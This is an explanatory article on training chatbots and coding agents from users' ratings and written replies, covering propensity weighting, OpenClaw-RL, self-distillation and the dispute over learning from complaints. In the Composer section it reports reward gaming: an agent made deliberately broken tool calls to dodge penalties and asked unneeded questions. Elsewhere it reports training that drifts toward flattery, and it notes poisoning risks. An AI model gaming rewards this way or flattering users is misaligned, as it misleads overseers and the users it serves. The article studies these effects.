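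The sample-size formula gives about 360 responses per style to detect the difference between 60% and 70% with 80% power. If one user in five responds, that takes about 1,800 prompts per style. The developer can then divide the heart rate for warm answers (0.18%) by the share of users who say they like them (60%) to get the propensity, 0.3%, and use it to weight the millions of voluntary reactions.

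Prompting users for ratings at random doesn't guarantee that those who respond are a random sample. Suppose 15% of users normally respond, but 25% do if they have just read a warm answer they liked. The prompted ratings would then show 71% approval for warm answers and 70% for plain ones, even though users actually approve of the plain ones more often. The developer should therefore record how many people dismiss the prompt for each style, although this doesn't reveal what those people thought.

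Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a prompt of roughly this kind. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the prompt reads "How is Claude doing this session?", Anthropic records dismissals as well as ratings, and users can set the probability that the prompt appears. But each rating covers a whole session, and Anthropic receives it without the conversation unless the user separately agrees to share it. Anthropic also rules out using responses to the prompt for training. To correct a reward model, a developer would need ratings of single messages, the text of those messages, and the user's permission.

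Paid annotators are another source of information. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, point out that expectation-maximisation methods for biased labels are not guaranteed to find the true classifier. They add a confidence score to each labelled positive example, such as the share of several annotators who call it positive. Dividing the chance of a label by this score gives the propensity. Kumagai and colleagues prove that their method can still find the best ranking when the scores are too high or too low, as long as their order is right. For chatbots, this would require annotators to rank answers as users do, but BlenderBot 3's annotators often disagreed with its users.

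Both kinds of extra data go out of date as training changes the chatbot, so a developer would need a new sample after each round of training.

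## Written replies as an alternative to reactions

Users who never tap a heart or a thumb often show what they thought of a response in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 108 conversations from two public collections, counting rephrased requests and requests for missing details as feedback, as well as complaints and praise. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly test chatbots, the user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 conversations. In WildChat, where people use a free chatbot for everyday tasks, it contained feedback in 30 of 34.

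Written feedback is therefore far less sparse than reactions, but the last response in a chat never gets a reply, and the end of a chat is where heart reactions cluster. People who have what they need may leave without replying, which may be why praise was rare in these conversations.

A reply can also contain more information than a tap. Suppose an agent describes a file without opening it, and the user writes, "you should have checked the file first". The developer learns that the response was bad and what the agent should have done. A thumbs-down would convey only the first. Researchers call the verdict an evaluative signal and the correction a directive signal. When Jaques and colleagues predicted emoji from users' replies, they kept only the verdict. Two methods published in March 2026 use the correction as well.

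### How OpenClaw-RL scores a reply

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains personal agents while people use them. The user runs OpenClaw on their own computer, and the language model behind it runs on a server. Each new request to the server includes what followed the agent's last step, either a user message or a tool's output. A second language model, the judge, scores the step +1, 0 or −1 based on what followed. The system can collect several scores and take the majority.

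The judge also decides whether what followed contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. The hint in this table is invented.

| What follows the agent's step | Score | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, looks good" | +1 | None |
| "You should have checked the file first" | −1 | Open the file before describing it |
| "Try again" | −1 | None |
| An unrelated question that settles nothing | 0 | None |

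Most steps get a score this way, partly because the judge's instructions treat the user moving on as a good sign. But users also move on when they haven't noticed a mistake, as with the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

The instructions also tell the judge to treat every request for a change as negative feedback. If a user likes a birthday message but asks for a shorter version to fit on a card, the judge is supposed to score the first draft −1, even though nothing was wrong with it.

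Agents often take several steps between user messages, which makes it harder to know what a reply refers to. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats the reply as evidence about everything the agent did since the user's previous message, and adds this evidence to the reward for completing the whole task. It cautions that users' reactions "are not correctness labels".

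### One loss for the score and the hint

OpenClaw-RL combines the two signals in one loss, which it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) in the agent's response:

loss = w₁ × score loss + w₂ × hint loss

Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. If the judge found no hint, the second term is zero.

The score loss raises the probability of every token in the response after a +1 vote and lowers it after a −1. GRPO subtracts the average score of several responses to the same prompt, but a live agent writes only one response, so the system uses the raw vote. If a user asks for changes to almost every essay, the agent gets a −1 for good and bad essays alike. These penalties would average out over many essays, but they add a lot of noise over one person's few sessions.

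The hint loss works as follows:

1. The system adds the hint to the original prompt.
2. The same model, now with the hint, calculates how probable it finds each token of the response the agent has already written. It doesn't write a new response.
3. At each position, the system takes the four tokens that were most probable without the hint and compares their probabilities with and without it.
4. Training makes a token more probable if the hint raised its probability, and less probable if the hint lowered it.

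The size of each adjustment depends on:

share of the four tokens' probability × log(probability with hint / probability without hint)

The logarithm can't go above 1 or below −1, so a single strange token can't dominate the update.

In a made-up example, the agent starts its answer with "The", as in "The file contains". Without the hint, "The" has a probability of 60%, "Let" (as in "Let me open the file") has 20%, and two other tokens share the rest. With the hint, "The" falls to 15% and "Let" rises to 70%. The log ratios are −1.4 and 1.3, which the limit clips to −1 and 1, so the adjustments are −0.6 for "The" and +0.2 for "Let". The score loss alone would also make "The" less probable, but it wouldn't favour "Let" over any other replacement.

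A vague or mistaken hint would train the agent toward worse responses, so the judge writes three hints and the system picks the one that least changes the agent's four most likely tokens across the response. This keeps training stable, but it probably also favours hints that suggest small changes.

### Ten sessions to learn a preference

To test the system, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users who work with school mathematics problems. A student wants homework answers that don't look AI-written, without bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wants detailed grading, which the researchers defined as at least 100 tokens. A teacher wants friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!"

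The users don't mention these preferences in their first message, but they ask for revisions when a response falls short. The agent passes once its first response satisfies the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took across five runs. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems, which store notes about the user and leave the model unchanged.

| Method | Three users share one model | One model per user |
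|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The figure of about 10 sessions applies only when the three users share a model. An agent trained for a single user needed 15 sessions, as many as an agent with a memory system, which is much easier to set up and undo. Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing is faster because the three users' goals support each other. A simpler explanation is that the system updates the model after every 16 examples, which three users supply faster than one, though this doesn't explain why training on hints alone got no faster with three users.

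Hints were the slowest method on their own, presumably because few replies contain one, but they helped when combined with scores. The gain depended on choosing the right hint. With a larger model, the combination took 12.5 sessions with selected hints and 16.1 with random ones, compared with 15.8 for scores alone. When the hint loss covered only the token the agent had written, and not the alternatives to it, the combination took 31.0 sessions instead of 10.3. Wang and colleagues got almost the same results with a larger judge.

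These tests measure the form of a response, not its quality. Before training, the teacher's agent wrote "Correct answer: 189 hours" about one solution. After training, it wrote several paragraphs full of emoji and praise, including "Brilliant work!" The new comment passes because it contains warm phrases, whether or not it helps the student. A user who tapped hearts on friendly comments could have taught the agent the same style.

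Wang and colleagues also warn that malicious users could poison a model that learns directly from their messages, and that a personal model may store private information in its weights. A memory system stores private information too, but the user can read its notes and delete them.

### Learning from the reply without a judge

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave out the judge, the score and the written hint. They add the user's next message to the prompt, tell the model to use it as guidance, and have the model reconsider the response it has already given. The signal for each token is:

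signal = log [P(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(token, given the conversation alone)]

Training then makes tokens with a positive signal more probable and those with a negative signal less probable. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the way it behaves when given a more informative prompt.

In one of their examples, the user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With illustrative numbers, seeing the complaint might raise the model's probability for "YES" from 80% to 88%, a signal of +0.1, and lower its probability for the comma that follows from 60% to 3%, a signal of −3.0. Training therefore discourages the extra words and keeps the answer, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against "YES" as well.

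The method also needs no special rule for users who change the subject. When a user asked for an email and then followed it with "What is 27\*4?", the signal was close to zero throughout the email. OpenClaw-RL's judge, by contrast, has to decide whether changing the subject means approval.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for containing user feedback. In another run, they used 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. AlpacaEval compares the quality of open-ended answers, IFEval checks whether a model follows exact instructions, and the Arena-Hard prompts in the last column cover mathematics and coding.

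| Model and training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected chats | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected chats | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random chats | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |

Most of these gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so an increase of 1.1 points means about six more correct answers. But the AlpacaEval and IFEval scores also rose for two other models, and imitation can't explain the gains. When Qwen3-4B only imitated the chatbot's responses in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, because older models had written those responses and users had often complained about them.

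With this method, the model quickly learned the tastes of individual simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual summaries, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. At the rate users rated BlenderBot 3, 50 responses would have received about two thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted.

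Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward. This is a problem if the user enjoys flattery, because flattery is then part of the reward. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

Another limit is that the model only reconsiders text it has already written. If an agent never opens files, the user's complaint can make "Let me open the file" more probable at the start, but the rest of the response still describes a file the agent hasn't read. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. The model learned little from reconsidering its own attempts with a hint. Training on solutions written with the hint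 helped much more, although reconsidering worked better on problems the model already solved most of the time. The paper proposes a compromise in which the hinted model rewrites only the faulty passage and the agent learns from that.

### Replies from real users

Simulated users explain themselves better than real users do. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check whether feedback was relevant, specific, well supported and possible to act on. The model found feedback that met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50.4% of tasks with real users. OpenClaw-RL's 10 sessions and the 50 exchanges with the summary reader both involved simulated users, so training with real users would probably take more interactions.

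Li and colleagues also split real replies into their separate points and sorted these by what the original task required.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Share in real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the task | Correcting a factual error | 19.4% |
| Optional preference | Asking for a kitchen analogy | 42.9% |
| No usable direction | Asking for an unrelated poem | 37.7% |

They use the first kind to change how the model normally answers. For the second, they train a separate component that decides whether a preference applies to the current task. One of their models scored 53.2 on a test of learning from feedback when the two kinds were handled separately, and 51.1 when both changed its normal behaviour. On the same test, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which makes no such distinction, raised one model's score from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered another's from 49.8 to 48.7.

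Written replies also share some of the biases of heart reactions. Liu and colleagues found that users praise chatbots for complying with improper requests. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on follow-up messages in WildChat, reports that users often respond negatively to correct refusals. A judge that scores every complaint as −1 would therefore discourage some refusals that the developer wants to keep.

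*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' responses to its agent Composer into rewards on a large scale and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. The code users keep is useful evidence beyond what they write. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users.

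Composer learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor had discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to avoid a negative reward by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Training on heart reactions had taught Meta's chatbot the opposite habit, and neither reward measured whether a question was needed.

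Cursor later trained a newer version of the agent with hints as well as a reward. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools, then trains the agent towards what it would have done with the hint. Cursor constructs these hints itself instead of taking them from users' replies. *HindSearch* (2026) adapts OpenClaw-RL's hints to agents that search for information, but applies them only to failed searches.

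### The dispute over real conversations

Liu and colleagues doubted that users' complaints make good training data. They collected chatbot responses that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of replacements, one based only on the user's request and the other based also on the old response and the complaint. They then trained two small models to imitate each set. The table shows the results with data from WildChat.

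| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Replacements from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replacements that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, but hurt on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Mistral still improved on WildBench because it was learning from a much stronger model, but it improved less than it did without the complaints. With data from LMSYS, the complaints again hurt both models on WildBench and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

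Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it should be vegan. Training then pairs the vegan replacement with the original request, which didn't mention veganism, so the model learns to add conditions that nobody asked for.

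A reward model also compared the two replacements directly. On LMSYS data, the replacement that used the complaint won only 19% of comparisons. This rose to 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint, which is still no better than chance.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) answer that the evaluation is at fault. They had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise 1,000 responses from real conversations, once with the user's feedback and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether each revision had fixed the problem the user raised. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

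| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision without feedback | 55% | 52% |
| Judge preferred the revision with feedback | 33% | 35% |

Some of these preferences are reasonable, because a revision made without feedback may fix the problem and improve other things as well. But even when only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

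Don-Yehiya and colleagues think a model has trouble recognising a correction it couldn't have made itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare the small model's revisions made with and without feedback, in cases where only the revision made with feedback was right. Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time for problems it could fix without feedback, and 72% for problems it could fix only with feedback. They also found that revisions made without feedback changed style more often, and that the judge tended to reward this.

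### How far the answer goes

The figures for real conversations are less certain than they look. When people repeated the check on 63 of the real examples, their agreement with the model had a kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checking model also read the same feedback as the model that wrote the revision, so a revision that adopted a user's mistake could count as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this measure an approximation.

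Their evidence is stronger for responses in which they had planted errors. For example, they removed the condition from a database command that deleted inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account. The correct answer was known, and agreement with people was much higher (kappa 0.81). Feedback that explained the fix raised the share of repaired responses from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 49.2% to 80.8% for the small one. This is good evidence that feedback helps a model repair the response it refers to.

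However, it doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' results. The 19% might be due to the judge not seeing the complaint, but the reward model still showed no preference when the complaint was included in its input. WildBench also consists of new requests, so there is no earlier complaint for a judge to miss. A judge's stylistic preferences might account for part of the lower scores there, but that would need a separate test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also only had models revise responses. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model to test this.

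The two studies also used different feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove feedback that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same question, and only 47.9% remained. Much of what it removed was personal taste, such as wanting a vegan recipe. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter. Both results could therefore be right if complaints help repair individual responses but teach a shared model other people's tastes. Training on filtered complaints and testing on WildBench would help settle the question. A personal agent has less need of the filter because it should learn its user's tastes.

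### A bare verdict and a full explanation

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much explanation the feedback on the planted errors included. A written reply of only "Wrong" gives about as much information as a thumbs-down.

| Feedback | Example | Fixed by large model | Fixed by small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Bare verdict | "Wrong." | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | "Check your if statement." | 92.8% | 65.9% |
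| Explains the fix | "It should be True, not False." | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, a bare verdict produced about a third of the improvement that a full explanation did. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, so the exact proportions are uncertain. When the planted error swapped a cause and its effect, the bare verdict "Wrong" lowered the large model's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. This could be chance, but a model told only that something is wrong may also change a part that was right.

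These models used the feedback to revise one response, whereas training can combine many ratings. If thousands of users give a thumbs-down to responses that invent the contents of files, a reward model can learn what those responses have in common without any explanation. A personal agent has only one user's ratings to learn from, so it needs explanations more.
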